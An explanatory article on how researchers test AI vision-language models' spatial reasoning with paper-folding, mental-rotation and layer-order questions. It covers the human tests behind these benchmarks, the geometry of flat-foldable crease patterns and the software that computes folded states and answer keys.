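# Testing spatial reasoning in AI models with folding, rotation and layer-order tasks

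## What folding, rotation and layering questions ask

Folding, rotation and layer-order tasks are test questions about what happens to a shape when someone folds it, turns it or stacks its parts. Psychologists have given them to people for decades. More recently, AI researchers have begun giving similar questions to vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. To score the models, they collect the questions into benchmarks, which are fixed sets with known answers.

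A simple question might start with a drawing of a square sheet of paper. A vertical and a horizontal line divide it into quarters: yellow at the upper left, green at the upper right, white at the lower left and grey at the lower right, each the same colour front and back. The left half of the horizontal line is red, and the rest of both lines is blue. Red marks a mountain fold, where the paper bends away from the viewer and the crease stands up as a ridge, and blue marks a valley fold, where it bends towards the viewer. Below the drawing are four small squares of equal size, one in each colour. The viewer folds the sheet flat, keeping the grey quarter face up on the table. Which small square shows the colour they then see from above?

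The drawing is a crease pattern, which shows every crease of the finished model on the unfolded sheet. It does not show the order of the folds, so the solver has to work that out. Here the vertical crease is a valley along its whole length, so the left half can fold over onto the right half. The horizontal crease changes from mountain to valley at the centre, which fits a sheet that was already doubled when the second fold was made. The left half was then lying face down, so the same bend counts as a mountain fold when seen from its front. Folding the upper half down over the lower half leaves a stack of grey, white, yellow and green, from the table upwards. The solver then matches this result to the options and answers green.

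A solver who mistakes the upper half of the vertical line for the red one will get the wrong answer, white, even if the rest of the reasoning is correct. All four options have the same outline, a small square, but they differ in layer order, which is which of two overlapping faces lies above the other. A face is a region between creases or paper edges that stays flat during folding. A full answer to a folding problem, called the folded state, gives both the position of every face and the order in which the faces are stacked.

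Published benchmarks use harder figures. *GamiBench* (2025) pairs a red-and-blue crease pattern with pictures of four folded models, labelled A to D, and adds a fifth answer, E, for an impossible fold. With four blue lines, for example, the coloured square above would have no flat folded state. *GamiBench*'s complex patterns have 40 or more creases. *ORIGAMISPACE* (2025) also contains questions about single parts of the problem: where a given point of the sheet ends up, how the layers stack, how many layers are in a given region, such as the thickest one, and how the angle or distance between two lines changes.

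### Three spatial abilities

Psychologists disagree about how to divide spatial ability, but many start from three categories that Linn and Petersen proposed in 1985. *The malleability of spatial skills*, a review of 217 training studies by Uttal, Meadow and colleagues, lists these categories and the tests that belong to each.

Spatial perception is the ability to judge directions relative to one's own body or to gravity when something in view is misleading. The standard example is the water-level task, where the misleading cue is the slant of a tilted container. *Instructors’ Gestural Accuracy Affects Geology Learning in Interaction with Students’ Spatial Skills* used a version in which people saw outlines of bottles tipped by 30, 45 or 60 degrees and drew the surface of the water inside. A line within 5 degrees of horizontal counted as correct.

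Mental rotation means working out how a rigid object looks after it is turned, for example to decide whether two drawings show the same block figure from different sides. Spatial visualization means working out the result of several changes to an object's parts, such as where the holes will be when a folded and punched sheet is opened. *The impact of an intervention program on students’ spatial reasoning* distinguishes the two by whether the object stays intact, as in mental rotation, or changes internally, as in spatial visualization. A rotation preserves the distance between any two points of the object, but a fold is guaranteed to do so only for points on the same face. In the coloured square, the four corners of the sheet start far apart and end up on top of one another.

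Researchers define these categories differently. Uttal and colleagues point out that Linn and Petersen's visualization category includes hidden-figure puzzles, in which nothing moves, and they prefer a scheme that puts mental rotation and paper folding in the same category. AI benchmarks differ too. *SpatialViz-Bench* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) treats mental rotation as one of four parts of spatial visualization, along with mental folding, inferring the inside of a solid, and imagining moving parts. *MentalBlackboard* (Yilmaz, Patel and colleagues, 2026) keeps pure rotation separate because the object does not change. A "spatial visualization" score can therefore include many rotation questions or none, so the tasks are a better guide than the label to what the score measures.

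### The human tests behind the benchmarks

The rotation questions go back to *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects* (Shepard and Metzler, 1971), in which eight adults each judged whether the two objects in 1,600 pairs of line drawings were the same. Every drawing showed ten cubes joined face to face into a rigid arm with three right-angled bends. In half of the pairs, the objects were the same, but one was turned by 0 to 180 degrees, in steps of 20, either in the plane of the picture or in depth. In the other half, one object was a turned mirror image of the other. People pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different".

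Shepard and Metzler used mirror images for the mismatched pairs to keep people from answering without rotating the objects. If the second object had been a different shape, a person could have spotted an odd feature, such as a longer arm. A mirror image has the same number of cubes and the same bends, so it has no such feature. They also chose unfamiliar shapes with no obvious meaning. They measured how long people took to judge each pair and found that the time rose steadily with the angle between the objects. Errors were rare. AI benchmarks have mostly kept the block figures and mirror images but score correct answers instead of response time.

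Vandenberg and Kuse (1978), in *Mental Rotations, a Group Test of Three-Dimensional Spatial Visualization*, turned the same figures into a paper-and-pencil test for groups. Each question shows a target and four other figures, and the person must find the two that are rotated copies of the target. In the version described in *Consistency of spatial ability performance in children, adolescents, and young adults*, a person earns the point only by choosing both correct figures.

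Folding questions have a different origin, the *Kit of Factor-Referenced Cognitive Tests (1976 Edition)* from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation. Researchers usually cite the kit by its lead author, Ekstrom. It contains 72 tests for 23 "factors", which are abilities that researchers infer from how people's scores on several tests rise and fall together. ETS offers the kit only for research, not for selecting or counselling people.

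Two of the kit's visualization tests involve folding. In the Paper Folding Test, a row of drawings shows a square sheet being folded two or three times, and the last drawing shows where someone punches a hole through it. The person picks which of five drawings shows the unfolded sheet. One fold and one punch through both layers make two holes, mirrored across the crease, and each further fold can double the number. The test has 20 questions, with three minutes for each set of ten. In the Surface Development Test, the person sees a solid object beside the flat pattern that folds into it, and matches numbered edges of the pattern to lettered edges of the solid. One marked surface shows how the two drawings line up. Similar questions ask about cubes and their nets, the flat patterns of six squares that fold into a cube.

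Neither test covers everything in the opening example. A punch goes through every layer, so in the Paper Folding Test the solver needs to know which parts of the sheet lie under the hole but not which part is on top. In the Surface Development Test, the faces end up side by side around a solid, so there are no layers to order. The origami benchmarks mostly introduced questions about layer order.

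AI researchers also use these tests for a different purpose than the one they were designed for. Psychologists linked the Paper Folding Test to an ability by comparing scores across many people. A model may reach the same answers in a different way, so researchers need new evidence that its score reflects that ability.

### From image to answer

A vision-language model receives the drawing as a grid of pixels. *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the usual three-part design. A vision encoder converts the image into a sequence of "visual tokens", each a list of numbers. A projector translates these into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model then processes them together with the question. In many systems, the encoder first cuts the image into small square patches and produces the tokens from them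 (Vo, *From Pixels to Prompts*, 2026). The language model writes its answer one piece of text at a time, and each piece depends on the image, the question and the text already written.

Fine lines can lose detail when an image is prepared for a model. According to OpenAI's developer guide, several of its recent models cover an image with patches of 32 by 32 pixels, so a drawing of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes 1,024 patches. Larger drawings may be shrunk first. At the "high" detail setting, GPT-6 Astra's input rules reduce a square image of 2,048 pixels a side to 1,600, while the rules for the older GPT-4o and GPT-5 reduce it to 768. At 768, a crease that was two pixels wide is less than one pixel wide. OpenAI also warns that its models may struggle with graphs in which colours or line styles vary, such as solid, dashed and dotted lines. Crease patterns use these same variations to distinguish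 mountain folds from valley folds. A wrong answer may therefore come from misreading the lines rather than from faulty reasoning about the folds.

### Choosing an answer or writing one

Most of these benchmarks are multiple choice. The model returns a letter, and a program compares it with the answer the benchmark counts as correct, called the ground truth. The wrong options, called distractors, largely determine what a question measures. *GamiBench* picks its distractors at random from pictures of other origami models in the collection. For *ORIGAMISPACE*'s questions about the finished figure, three origami enthusiasts wrote the distractors, looking for objects that the creases might plausibly suggest. For example, a boat's crease pattern resembles a hat's if a few creases are removed. *Can AI Understand the Language of Origami?* (2026) shows one stage of a fold and four candidates for the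 next stage. In one version, the wrong candidates come from unrelated folding sequences, so a solver might reject them at a glance. In another, a program alters the folding instruction and carries out the altered fold from the same starting stage, so every candidate looks like a sensible continuation.

Scores on such questions are hard to interpret without the chance level, the score expected from guessing. It is 25% with four equally likely options, 20% with five, and 50% for a same-or-different question. Vandenberg and Kuse's format has a chance level of about 17%, because there are six ways to pick two figures out of four and only one earns the point. On a short test, a guesser can also score above or below the chance level by luck. Wang and colleagues report random baselines from about 16% to 31% for their twelve tasks, which have 80 to 120 questions each. A score a few points above 25%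 on one such task is therefore weak evidence that a model is doing better than guessing.

Yilmaz and colleagues object to multiple choice for different reasons. A solver can rule out options or compare features without doing the folding, and a wrong letter doesn't show what went wrong. Their benchmark is open-ended. In its hole-punching questions, the model must list every hole in the unfolded sheet, with its shape, size, direction and location. With 32 possible locations, there are 35,960 ways to place four holes, so a blind guess is very unlikely to be right.

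The stricter of their two scores, exact match, gives credit only if every part of the answer is right. The other, partial accuracy, is

M / (G + max(0, P − G)),

where G is the number of holes in the correct answer, P the number that the model lists, and M the number of listed holes that match completely. Suppose the sheet has four holes. A model that lists four and gets three right scores 3/4. If it lists six and gets three right, it scores 3/6, because the two extra holes count against it. Under exact match both answers score zero. The two measures can thus give very different impressions of the same model, and neither is comparable with a multiple-choice percentage.

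### Why benchmark designers use folding

*ORIGAMISPACE* gives the main reasons for testing models with folding. Each fold acts on the result of the previous one, so a solver has to keep an accurate picture of the sheet from step to step. In the opening example, the solver can make sense of the second fold only by remembering that the left half is already face down. The rules are also exact. Paper does not stretch, tear or pass through itself, and mathematicians have worked out conditions that any flat fold must meet. An origami compiler, software that computes the folded state from a crease pattern, can therefore supply the answer. Few other tests of everyday physical reasoning have answer keys that don't depend on human judgement.

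Software can produce the questions as well. Wang and colleagues worry that puzzles from public IQ tests and mathematics contests may already be in a model's training data, so the model could answer correctly from memory. They generate most of their questions with a program and can replace them with new ones. Yilmaz and colleagues' program produces more than 12,000 different folding-and-punching set-ups before it adds any rotations.

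These programs are exact, but they treat paper as an idealised sheet and leave out the handling that real origami involves. *Origami as a Real-Image Benchmark for Procedural State-Transition Reasoning* (2026) instead uses photographs of partly folded origami, and includes steps such as tucking a flap, inserting one part into another and reversing a fold. An AI model could do well on clean line drawings and still fail to follow the folding in photographs like these.

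## When a crease pattern folds flat and where each part lands

*The Combinatorics of Flat Folds* (Hull, 2002) assumes an idealised sheet with no thickness, creases with no width, and no folding errors. Whether a crease pattern can fold flat is then a question of geometry, and a program can partly answer this by measuring angles at each vertex, a point inside the sheet where creases meet. The rules below do not apply where a crease runs off the edge of the paper.

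### Angles around a vertex

Kawasaki's theorem concerns the angles between neighbouring creases. Number the angles in order around the vertex, then add up the odd-numbered ones and the even-numbered ones separately. If the two sums are equal, some choice of mountain and valley folds will flatten the vertex. If they differ, none will. The angles on a flat sheet total 360°, so each sum has to be 180°. For a vertex with four creases,

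α₁ + α₃ = α₂ + α₄ = 180°.

A vertex with angles of 80°, 100°, 70° and 110° cannot fold flat, because its alternate angles sum to 80° + 70° = 150° and 100° + 110° = 210° instead of 180° each. A vertex with angles of 60°, 90°, 120° and 90° meets this condition, since 60° + 120° and 90° + 90° both equal 180°.

To show why the sums must match, Hull imagines an ant walking around the vertex on the folded paper, reversing direction at every crease. With the angles that fail, the ant goes 80° clockwise, 100° back, 70° clockwise and 110° back, and ends 60° from where it started. On the unfolded sheet, the same walk is a full circle back to the start, so the folded paper would have to tear or stretch to close the gap. With the angles that pass, the ant moves from 0° to 60°, −30°, 90° and back to 0°.

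*Realization and Connectivity of the Graphs of Origami Flat Foldings* (2018) explains the theorem using area instead. Near a flat-folded vertex, every spot has as many layers facing up as facing down, so the total area facing up must equal the total area facing down. As a result, where four or more creases meet, every angle must be less than 180°, which is easy to see in a drawing.

The other half of the theorem, that equal sums are enough, is harder to prove because the layers must also avoid passing through each other. Demaine proves it by construction in *Lecture 3* of an MIT course on folding. He cuts the paper along the crease where the ant gets farthest from its start, then folds the remaining creases alternately mountain and valley, like an accordion. The two cut edges line up because the sums are equal, and no other layer reaches past them, so they can be glued back together.

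Turning one crease moves some angle from one sum to the other, so a 30° turn can repair the failing vertex, for example by changing its angles to 80°, 70°, 100° and 110°. A one-degree turn would stop a passing vertex from folding flat, although the drawing would look almost the same. Rounding causes a related problem in software. Eppstein (2024) notes in *Computational Complexities of Folding* that folding programs generally use approximate numbers, so a program may accept a folded state that is mathematically impossible.

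### Counting mountains and valleys

Kawasaki's theorem does not determine which creases should be mountains and which should be valleys. Maekawa's theorem limits the options, because it states that the numbers of mountain and valley creases differ by exactly two at any interior vertex of a flat-folded sheet. The coloured square in the opening example has one red line and three blue lines at its centre, so it meets this condition. The version with four blue lines has a difference of four, so it cannot fold flat.

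*On the Mathematics of Flat Origamis* (Hull, 1994) gives a proof that the creases folded one way at a flat-folded vertex outnumber those folded the other way by two. Jan Siwanowicz, a high-school student, found the proof during a summer course in 1993. Cutting the tip off the folded vertex leaves an edge that forms a flattened polygon, with one corner for each crease. Each interior angle is 0° or 360°, depending on the crease's fold direction. With four creases, the angles total 360°, so one is 360° and three are 0°, which means three creases fold one way and one folds the other. With n creases, the angles total (n − 2) × 180°, so (n − 2)/2 of them are 360° and (n + 2)/2 are 0°, a difference of two. These counts must be whole numbers, so a vertex with an odd number of creases can never fold flat.

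The count applies to each vertex, not to the whole sheet. In Hull's crease pattern for the traditional crane, mountains outnumber valleys by 15.

The theorems are not named after everyone who discovered them. According to Hull's *Maekawa and Kawasaki Revisited and Extended*, Kawasaki and Maekawa found them in the early 1980s, and Jacques Justin also found both that decade. Stewart Robertson had already proved in 1977 that the alternate angles must sum to 180°, after thinking about the creases in a sheet of paper crumpled and crushed against a desk.

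### The smallest angle

An assignment of mountains and valleys can satisfy Maekawa's theorem and still not fold flat. The vertex with angles of 60°, 90°, 120° and 90° has four creases, so it has 2⁴ = 16 possible assignments. Eight of them satisfy the theorem, because any one of the four creases can differ from the other three, and that crease can be a mountain or a valley. Only four of those eight fold flat.

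The two creases beside the 60° face must be one mountain and one valley, because that face is narrower than the 90° face on either side. If both creases were valleys, both 90° faces would fold onto the same side of the 60° face, and each is wide enough to stick out past the opposite crease. Whichever lay closer to the 60° face would then have to pass through the crease that joins the other 90° face to the 60° face. The same collision would happen with two mountains. One of these two creases must therefore be the odd one out, which leaves two choices for the odd crease and two for its direction.

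Hull, Michelen and Yap (2025) call this the Big-Little-Big theorem in *On Random Locally Flat-Foldable Origami*. It applies to any angle strictly smaller than both of its neighbours. The restriction is looser when neighbouring angles are equal. When all four angles are 90°, as in the coloured square, all eight assignments fold. When they are 60°, 60°, 120° and 120°, the two smallest angles are adjacent and six assignments fold.

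Demaine describes how a program can extend the rule into a complete test of one vertex. The program finds an angle that is no larger than either neighbour and whose two creases bend in opposite directions. It folds both creases and treats the overlapping layers as glued together. If the three angles were a, b and c, with b in the middle, they now act as a single angle of a − b + c, and the paper becomes a cone with two fewer creases. The program repeats this until two creases are left, then checks that they bend the same way. If it can't find a suitable angle before then, the assignment is impossible. For the vertex above, one step turns 90°, 60° and 90° into 120°, which matches the 120° angle on the other side.

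Counting mountain and valley creases becomes a less reliable test of flat folding as a vertex gains creases. *Counting Mountain-Valley Assignments for Flat Folds* (Hull, 2003) analyzes a six-crease vertex with angles of 100°, 70°, 50°, 40°, 30° and 70°. Of its 64 possible mountain-valley assignments, 30 satisfy Maekawa's theorem, but only 8 fold flat. A solver who only counts mountain and valley creases would therefore accept 22 assignments that cannot fold flat.

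### Where each face lands

Folding paper flat along a crease reflects one side across that crease. Eppstein uses this to find the position of every face by keeping one face fixed, reflecting each neighbouring face across the crease they share, and continuing outwards until every face has a place. To find where a particular point lands, one can trace a path from its face to the fixed one and reflect the point across each crease on the way, using the crease lines of the unfolded sheet. Mountain and valley folds give the same positions, so the calculation doesn't need to distinguish between them.

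Put the coloured square on a grid with its centre at (0, 0) and its corners two units away in each direction. The creases lie along the two axes. Keep the grey quarter at the lower right fixed, and follow the point (−2, −1) in the white quarter at the lower left. The direct path to grey crosses the lower half of the vertical crease. Reflecting across that line changes the sign of the first coordinate, so the point lands at (2, −1). The long way round goes through yellow and green, and crosses the horizontal crease, the vertical crease and the horizontal crease again:

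(−2, −1) → (−2, 1) → (2, 1) → (2, −1).

Both paths give the same answer. They must if the sheet stays in one piece, because a point on the paper cannot be in two places.

Swinging the lower half of the vertical crease 45° to the left makes it run from the centre to the lower-left corner. The point is still in the white face. The long path still gives (2, −1), but the direct path now crosses a diagonal crease, and reflecting across it swaps the coordinates and puts the point at (−1, −2). The paper would have to tear because the two paths put the same point in different places. The angles around the centre are now 90°, 90°, 45° and 135°, with alternate sums of 135° and 225°, so Kawasaki's theorem also rules out the pattern.

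The two tests agree because of how reflections combine. Two paths to the same face make a closed loop, and they give the same position only if the reflections around that loop cancel out. Reflecting across two lines that meet is the same as rotating by twice the angle between them. Around a vertex with four creases, the four reflections therefore add up to a rotation of 2(α₁ + α₃), which leaves the paper where it was only if α₁ + α₃ is 180°. Hull sketches how to break a loop around many vertices into loops around one vertex each, so checking every vertex is enough on a sheet without holes. *Box Pleating is Hard* (Akitaya, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) states the full result, that a pattern has a consistent set of landing positions exactly when every interior vertex satisfies Kawasaki's condition, and that this set is unique.

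Each reflection also turns a face over. A face ends up the same way up as the fixed face if the path between them crosses an even number of creases, and upside down if it crosses an odd number. In the coloured square, yellow ends face up, and white and green end face down. *Finding Some Impossibility of Flat-Folding of Given Origami Crease Pattern* (Nakajima, 2025) uses this fact to build the folded layout. The method assigns each face one of two colours so that neighbours differ, flips every face of one colour, and joins the pieces along their creases, letting them overlap.

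A model could use these positions alone to answer several kinds of *ORIGAMISPACE* question, such as where a marked point lands or how many layers cover a spot, without working out which face is on top. The positions are not enough to answer the opening example, because all four quarters land on the same small square.

### Patterns that pass at every vertex and still fail

A pattern can pass Kawasaki's test at every vertex and have a landing place for every face, yet be impossible to fold. Hull gives an example with a triangle of creases in the middle of the sheet and two more creases running outwards from each corner. If the triangle is equilateral, each corner is the vertex worked out above, with angles of 60°, 90°, 120° and 90°, and has four valid assignments on its own. The smallest angle at each corner lies inside the triangle, so the two sides that meet there must fold in opposite directions.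 All three sides would have to differ from one another, which is impossible with only two directions.

Other patterns fail because a flap is too long. In a two-vertex example from Hull, both vertices pass and the mountains and valleys are consistent, but some flap always runs into a crease elsewhere on the sheet. Lengthening one crease, or moving the vertices relative to the paper's edge, makes the pattern foldable. The angles around a vertex don't determine these lengths, so the software behind *Can AI Understand the Language of Origami?* checks the pattern against both theorems, then searches for a folded state of the whole sheet. Akitaya and colleagues proved that this search problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly.

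How often a pattern passes every vertex check but still can't fold flat depends on where the patterns come from. Hull and colleagues describe a two-by-five square grid, discovered by Justin, that is valid at every vertex but can't fold flat. Folding the central creases sends the two ends of the sheet in the same direction, so one end would have to nest inside the other, which is impossible. Any larger grid that contains this arrangement can't fold flat either. They used this to prove that if an assignment is picked at random from those valid at every vertex, the chance that the whole grid folds flat shrinks exponentially with the grid's size.

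Demaine guessed that in much real-world origami, a pattern that passes the check at every vertex will usually fold. Passing every check is poor evidence that a pattern folds when a benchmark generates its patterns at random, because random assignments, unlike most designers' crease patterns, don't come from a model that someone has folded.

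## Which layer lies on top of which

Once a program has found where every face lands, it still has to work out the layer order, one pair of overlapping faces at a time. Faces that don't overlap have no order. The four quarters of the coloured square all overlap, so there are six pairs to decide.

In *Computing Flat-Folded States*, Akitaya, Demaine and Ku (2024) write the order of two faces as a number Λᵢⱼ, which is +1 if face i is above face j and −1 if it is below. One number per pair is enough only if every face is convex, with no inward corners. Eppstein's *A Parameterized Algorithm for Flat Folding* (2023) shows a pattern with two valley folds and two L-shaped faces, where one L is above the other in one place and below it in another. Splitting each L into rectangles, along a line that stays flat, solves the problem.

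Layers can overlap in a cycle, with no top or bottom layer. For example, the four flaps of a cardboard box can close so that each one lies over the next, all the way round. Flat-folded paper can contain similar cycles, and *Folding Flat Crease Patterns with Thick Materials* (2016) has to exclude them because its method needs an order without loops. A cycle is impossible only where all the faces in it cover a common spot. The compiler behind *ORIGAMISPACE* treats a loop of three layers as a sign that paper has passed through itself, which is correct only if all three layers cover a common spot.

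Mountain and valley labels determine the order of faces that share a crease. A valley fold brings the fronts of the two faces together, so the face with its front pointing down ends up on top. A mountain fold brings the backs together, so the face with its front pointing up ends up on top. In the coloured square, the labels alone determine the order of the whole stack, because each quarter shares a crease with the one directly above it.

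### Four rules that stop paper crossing itself

A solver needs further rules for faces that don't share a crease. *Box Pleating is Hard*, by Akitaya and colleagues, uses food names for three of them. A taco is a folded crease with the two faces it joins, and a tortilla is a piece of paper that continues flat.

Layer order is transitive where three faces cover the same spot, so if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C. Three faces make three pairs, and asking which face is on top in each pair gives eight possible combinations of answers. Six of these are stacks, and the other two are loops, such as A above B, B above C and C above A, which transitivity rules out.

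Under the taco-tortilla rule, a face that extends across a folded crease can't lie between the two faces joined at that crease, because the fold would cut through it. In a folded strip with panels 3, 1 and 3 centimetres long, each long panel extends past the crease that joins the short panel to the other long one. Neither long panel can therefore lie between the other two panels. The short panel must be in the middle, so one crease must be a mountain and the other a valley. With two valleys, both long panels would be on the same side of the short one, and the strip could not fold flat. The Big-Little-Big theorem describes the same collision around a vertex.

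Under the tortilla-tortilla rule, a flat sheet of paper that is above another on the left can't be below it on the right, since the two would have to pass through each other somewhere in between. This holds automatically within a single convex face, so a program has to check it only at creases that the finished model leaves unfolded, such as the extra lines that split an L shape into rectangles.

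The taco-taco rule applies when two folded creases land on the same line and all four of their faces overlap. The pair of faces joined by one crease can lie entirely above the other pair or sit inside it, but the two pairs can't interleave. The coloured square contains both permitted arrangements. From the table upwards, its stack is grey, white, yellow, green. The two halves of the vertical crease land together and join grey to white and yellow to green, so one pair lies above the other. The two halves of the horizontal crease also land together and join white to yellow and grey to green, so the white-yellow pair sits inside the grey-green one. Swapping white and yellow would make the pairs joined by the vertical crease interleave.

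For a crease joining faces i and j and another joining k and l, a program can test this with a sum:

Λᵢₖ + Λᵢₗ + Λⱼₖ + Λⱼₗ must be −4, 0 or 4.

A sum of 4 or −4 means that one pair is entirely above the other. Nested pairs give 0, and interleaved pairs give 2 or −2. A sum of 0 can also come from a loop, so the program needs the transitivity rule as well. Akitaya, Demaine and Ku proved that, for convex faces, if a set of decisions satisfies all four rules, the paper can lie in that order without passing through itself.

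### A strip of four panels

A strip of four equal panels illustrates how many layer orders the rules allow. The panels are numbered 1 to 4 from left to right, panel 1 stays face up on the table, and stacks are listed from bottom to top. When the strip is folded, every panel lines up with panel 1. The creases between panels 1 and 2 and between panels 3 and 4 lie on the right edge of the stack, and the crease between panels 2 and 3 lies on the left.

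No panel extends past an edge, so the taco-tortilla rule never applies. Only the two creases on the right can collide. Four panels can be stacked in 24 orders, and in eight of them the creases collide because panels 1 and 2 interleave with panels 3 and 4. The drawings in *Stamp Folding* confirm that the other 16 orders can all be folded.

Panels 1 and 3 are face up, and panels 2 and 4 are face down. If the creases are labelled valley, mountain, valley, then 2 is above 1, 3 is above 2 and 4 is above 3, so the only possible stack is 1-2-3-4 from bottom to top.

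If all three creases are valleys, the labels mean that 2 is above both 1 and 3, and 4 is above 3. They leave some pairs undetermined, such as 1 and 3. Five stacking orders fit these labels, and the taco-taco rule eliminates two of them.

| Stack, bottom to top | Positions of panels 1 and 2 | Positions of panels 3 and 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-3-2-4 | 1st and 3rd | 2nd and 4th | creases cross |
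| 1-3-4-2 | 1st and 4th | 2nd and 3rd | folds |
| 3-1-2-4 | 2nd and 3rd | 1st and 4th | folds |
| 3-1-4-2 | 2nd and 4th | 1st and 3rd | creases cross |
| 3-4-1-2 | 3rd and 4th | 1st and 2nd | folds |

All three orders are easy to make with a real strip. Rolling it up from the panel 4 end gives 1-3-4-2. Rolling it up from the panel 1 end, then turning it over so that panel 1 is face up, gives 3-1-2-4. Folding both end panels inwards, closing the strip in the middle and again turning it over gives 3-4-1-2. All three leave the same crease pattern of three valleys when the strip is unfolded.

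Hull, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) prove more generally, in *The stamp folding problem from a mountain-valley perspective*, that a strip with n creases, all folded the same way, has exactly n valid stacks. In each stack the paper forms two spirals, one at each end, and the stacks differ in how many panels belong to each spiral. Only strictly alternating folds allow just one stack. A four-panel strip has eight possible labellings. The two alternating ones have one stack each, the two with three equal folds have three each, and the other four have two each, for a total of 16 stacks.

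### When a layering question has several correct answers

A layering question can therefore have more than one correct answer even when the crease pattern marks every mountain and valley. For the strip with three valleys, panel 2 and panel 4 are both correct answers to "Which panel is on top?" If an answer key listed only panel 2, a solver who answered panel 4 would be marked wrong, even though the strip can be folded that way.

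Other questions about the same strip have only one answer. In every valid stack, panel 2 is above panel 3, there are four layers, and the finished outline is the same. A question is unambiguous if its answer is the same in every valid stack, and a benchmark designer can check this only by computing all the stacks or by proving that the relevant pair of panels has a forced order. *ORIGAMISPACE* describes a crease pattern as determining one folded shape "subject to constraints", and its compiler reports an error for ambiguous patterns.

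Ambiguity becomes more common as strips get longer. *Number of ways of folding a strip of n labeled stamps*, an entry in OEIS, an online catalogue of number sequences, lists 50 stacks for five panels and 14,060 for ten. Ten panels have nine creases, which can be labelled in 512 ways, so each labelling has more than 27 stacks on average.

Sheets with more than one row behave similarly. *Exact Labelled Layer-Order Classification for Period-2 Mountain-Valley Assignments* (Fofonov, 2026) counts the stacks for sheets with two rows of squares and labels that repeat every two creases. On a sheet two squares high and four wide, 16 such labellings pass the vertex rules. Eight of them have one stack, four have five stacks and four have seven. One of the labellings with seven stacks comes from folding the sheet in half lengthwise and then making three equal folds in the same direction, as with the strip.

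### How a solver finds the valid orders

Flat-Folder, an open-source program written by Ku, finds valid layer orders using the method in *Computing Flat-Folded States*. It first works out where the faces land and lists every pair that overlaps. Each pair is an unknown with two possible values, above or below. The program then finds every place where one of the crossing rules applies and records which unknowns that rule connects.

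Next, the program fills in the values that the crease labels determine. Each new value may force others, so the program looks up every rule that involves it. For example, if A is above B and B is above C, the program records that A is above C, then checks what follows from that. It stops when no more values are forced. If two rules require opposite values for the same pair, the pattern has no folded state.

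The four-panel strip has six unknowns, and the labels determine three of them. If the folds are valley, mountain, valley, transitivity determines the other three, so no search is needed. If all three folds are valleys, transitivity determines none of them. The orders of panels 1 and 3, 1 and 4, and 2 and 4 remain open, which leaves eight combinations to try. The three that satisfy all the rules are the stacks in the table.

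Each extra unknown doubles the number of combinations, so trying them all soon becomes impractical in a larger pattern. Flat-Folder reduces the work by splitting the remaining unknowns into groups that no rule connects. For example, a flap at one corner of a model may be free to lie above or below its neighbour whatever happens at the opposite corner, so the program can solve the two corners separately. If a model has ten such groups with three unknowns each, searching them separately means trying 80 combinations (eight per group) instead of 2³⁰, which is more than a billion.

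The program can also count folded states without listing them, by multiplying the number of solutions for each group. Akitaya, Demaine and Ku construct a fully labelled square pattern with four independent flaps that can each sit in four positions among a set of pleats. The pattern has 4⁴ = 256 folded states, but the program needs to store only the 16 arrangements of individual flaps.

Real designs can have far more folded states. For Satoshi Kamiya's Ryujin 2.1, which has 5,773 faces, Flat-Folder starts with 453,998 unknowns and more than 30 million transitivity rules. After it fills in the forced values, the remaining unknowns fall into 248 groups. Of these, 238 have two solutions each, and the largest has 633,184. Multiplying the number of solutions for every group gives more than 9 × 10⁸⁴ folded states. Many of these could look alike from outside, because swapping two hidden layers changes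 the folded state but not the visible surface.

Akitaya, Demaine and Ku tested the program on 366 foldable patterns by 58 designers, with between 7 and 11,859 faces, and on 375 patterns drawn on small grids. Within seconds or minutes, it found at least one folded state for every pattern and could find all the states for most of them. Patterns with a large connected group take longer, and the program normally stops after 10,000 solutions per group. Because of this limit, its list of states may be incomplete, so a layering question with only one answer in the list could have another.

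### Hard in general, manageable at puzzle size

Bern and Hayes (1996) showed in *The complexity of flat origami* that it is NP-hard to decide whether some choice of mountains and valleys lets a pattern fold flat. Finding a layer order is also NP-hard, even when a valid choice is given. The second result matters more for layering questions, since benchmark patterns usually come with their mountains and valleys labelled.

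Akitaya and colleagues later found an error in the proof. Bern and Hayes had built crease patterns that work like logic circuits, with pleats as wires. In one part of the design, two wires crossing at 45 degrees could interfere. *Box Pleating is Hard* gives a new proof that uses only right-angled crossings. It also strengthens the result by using only creases that lie on a square grid or on the diagonals of the squares.

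The new proof turns a known hard puzzle into a folding problem. The puzzle is to set many variables to true or false so that no group of three on a given list has three equal values. In the crease pattern, a narrow bundle of parallel creases represents each variable. The bundle can stack in two ways, one for true and one for false, even when every crease has a label. Where three bundles meet, three equal values would put layer a above b, b above c and c above a. Transitivity rules out that loop, so the sheet folds flat only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for folding every such sheet would therefore also solve every such puzzle quickly, and nobody knows how to do that.

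These results describe how the work grows in the worst case as patterns get larger, and they do not imply that any particular small pattern is hard. The folding programs in *Can AI Understand the Language of Origami?* have between 1 and 13 statements, and the origami models in *ORIGAMISPACE* take 8.2 folding steps on average. Even if such a pattern left 20 connected unknowns after the forced choices, a computer would have only about a million combinations to try. NP-hardness is therefore a poor explanation for an AI model's wrong answer about a sheet with a dozen faces, although working through even eight combinations in writing takes care.

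The number of layers doesn't reliably predict difficulty. Akitaya and colleagues showed that the problem stays hard even when no spot has more than 25 layers, or 9 if the creases have no labels. Eppstein's 2023 method is fast when there are both few layers and simple connections between the folded regions. Fofonov cites a 2012 algorithm by Tom Morgan that quickly decides whether a labelled sheet with two rows of squares folds flat. The same question was still open for larger rectangular grids when *Box Pleating is Hard* appeared.

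Checking a proposed layer order is much easier than finding one. Once the overlaps are known, the time to check every rule grows at most with the cube of the number of faces, so doubling the faces multiplies the work by at most about eight. A benchmark could therefore ask a model for a full layer order and accept any valid one, instead of comparing it with a single stored answer.

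## How software produces and checks the correct answers

Most benchmarks store a single correct answer for each question, and software computes only some of these answers. A layering question about a paper crane illustrates the process. *ORIGAMISPACE* uses 350 origami models collected from tutorial websites, forums, books and Flat-Folder's example files. Each model has a crease pattern, pictures of the folding steps and an image of the finished object. The traditional crane, one of these models, takes 12 steps.

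The compiler can't read a drawing, so the crane's crease pattern must be written as code. The code lists the coordinates of every point, the two ends of every line, the corners of every face and a letter for each line's type, such as M for mountain, V for valley and B for the border of the paper. The compiler then computes the flat-folded shape from this code. The researchers extended an existing compiler to also record where each crease ends up and which layers lie above which.

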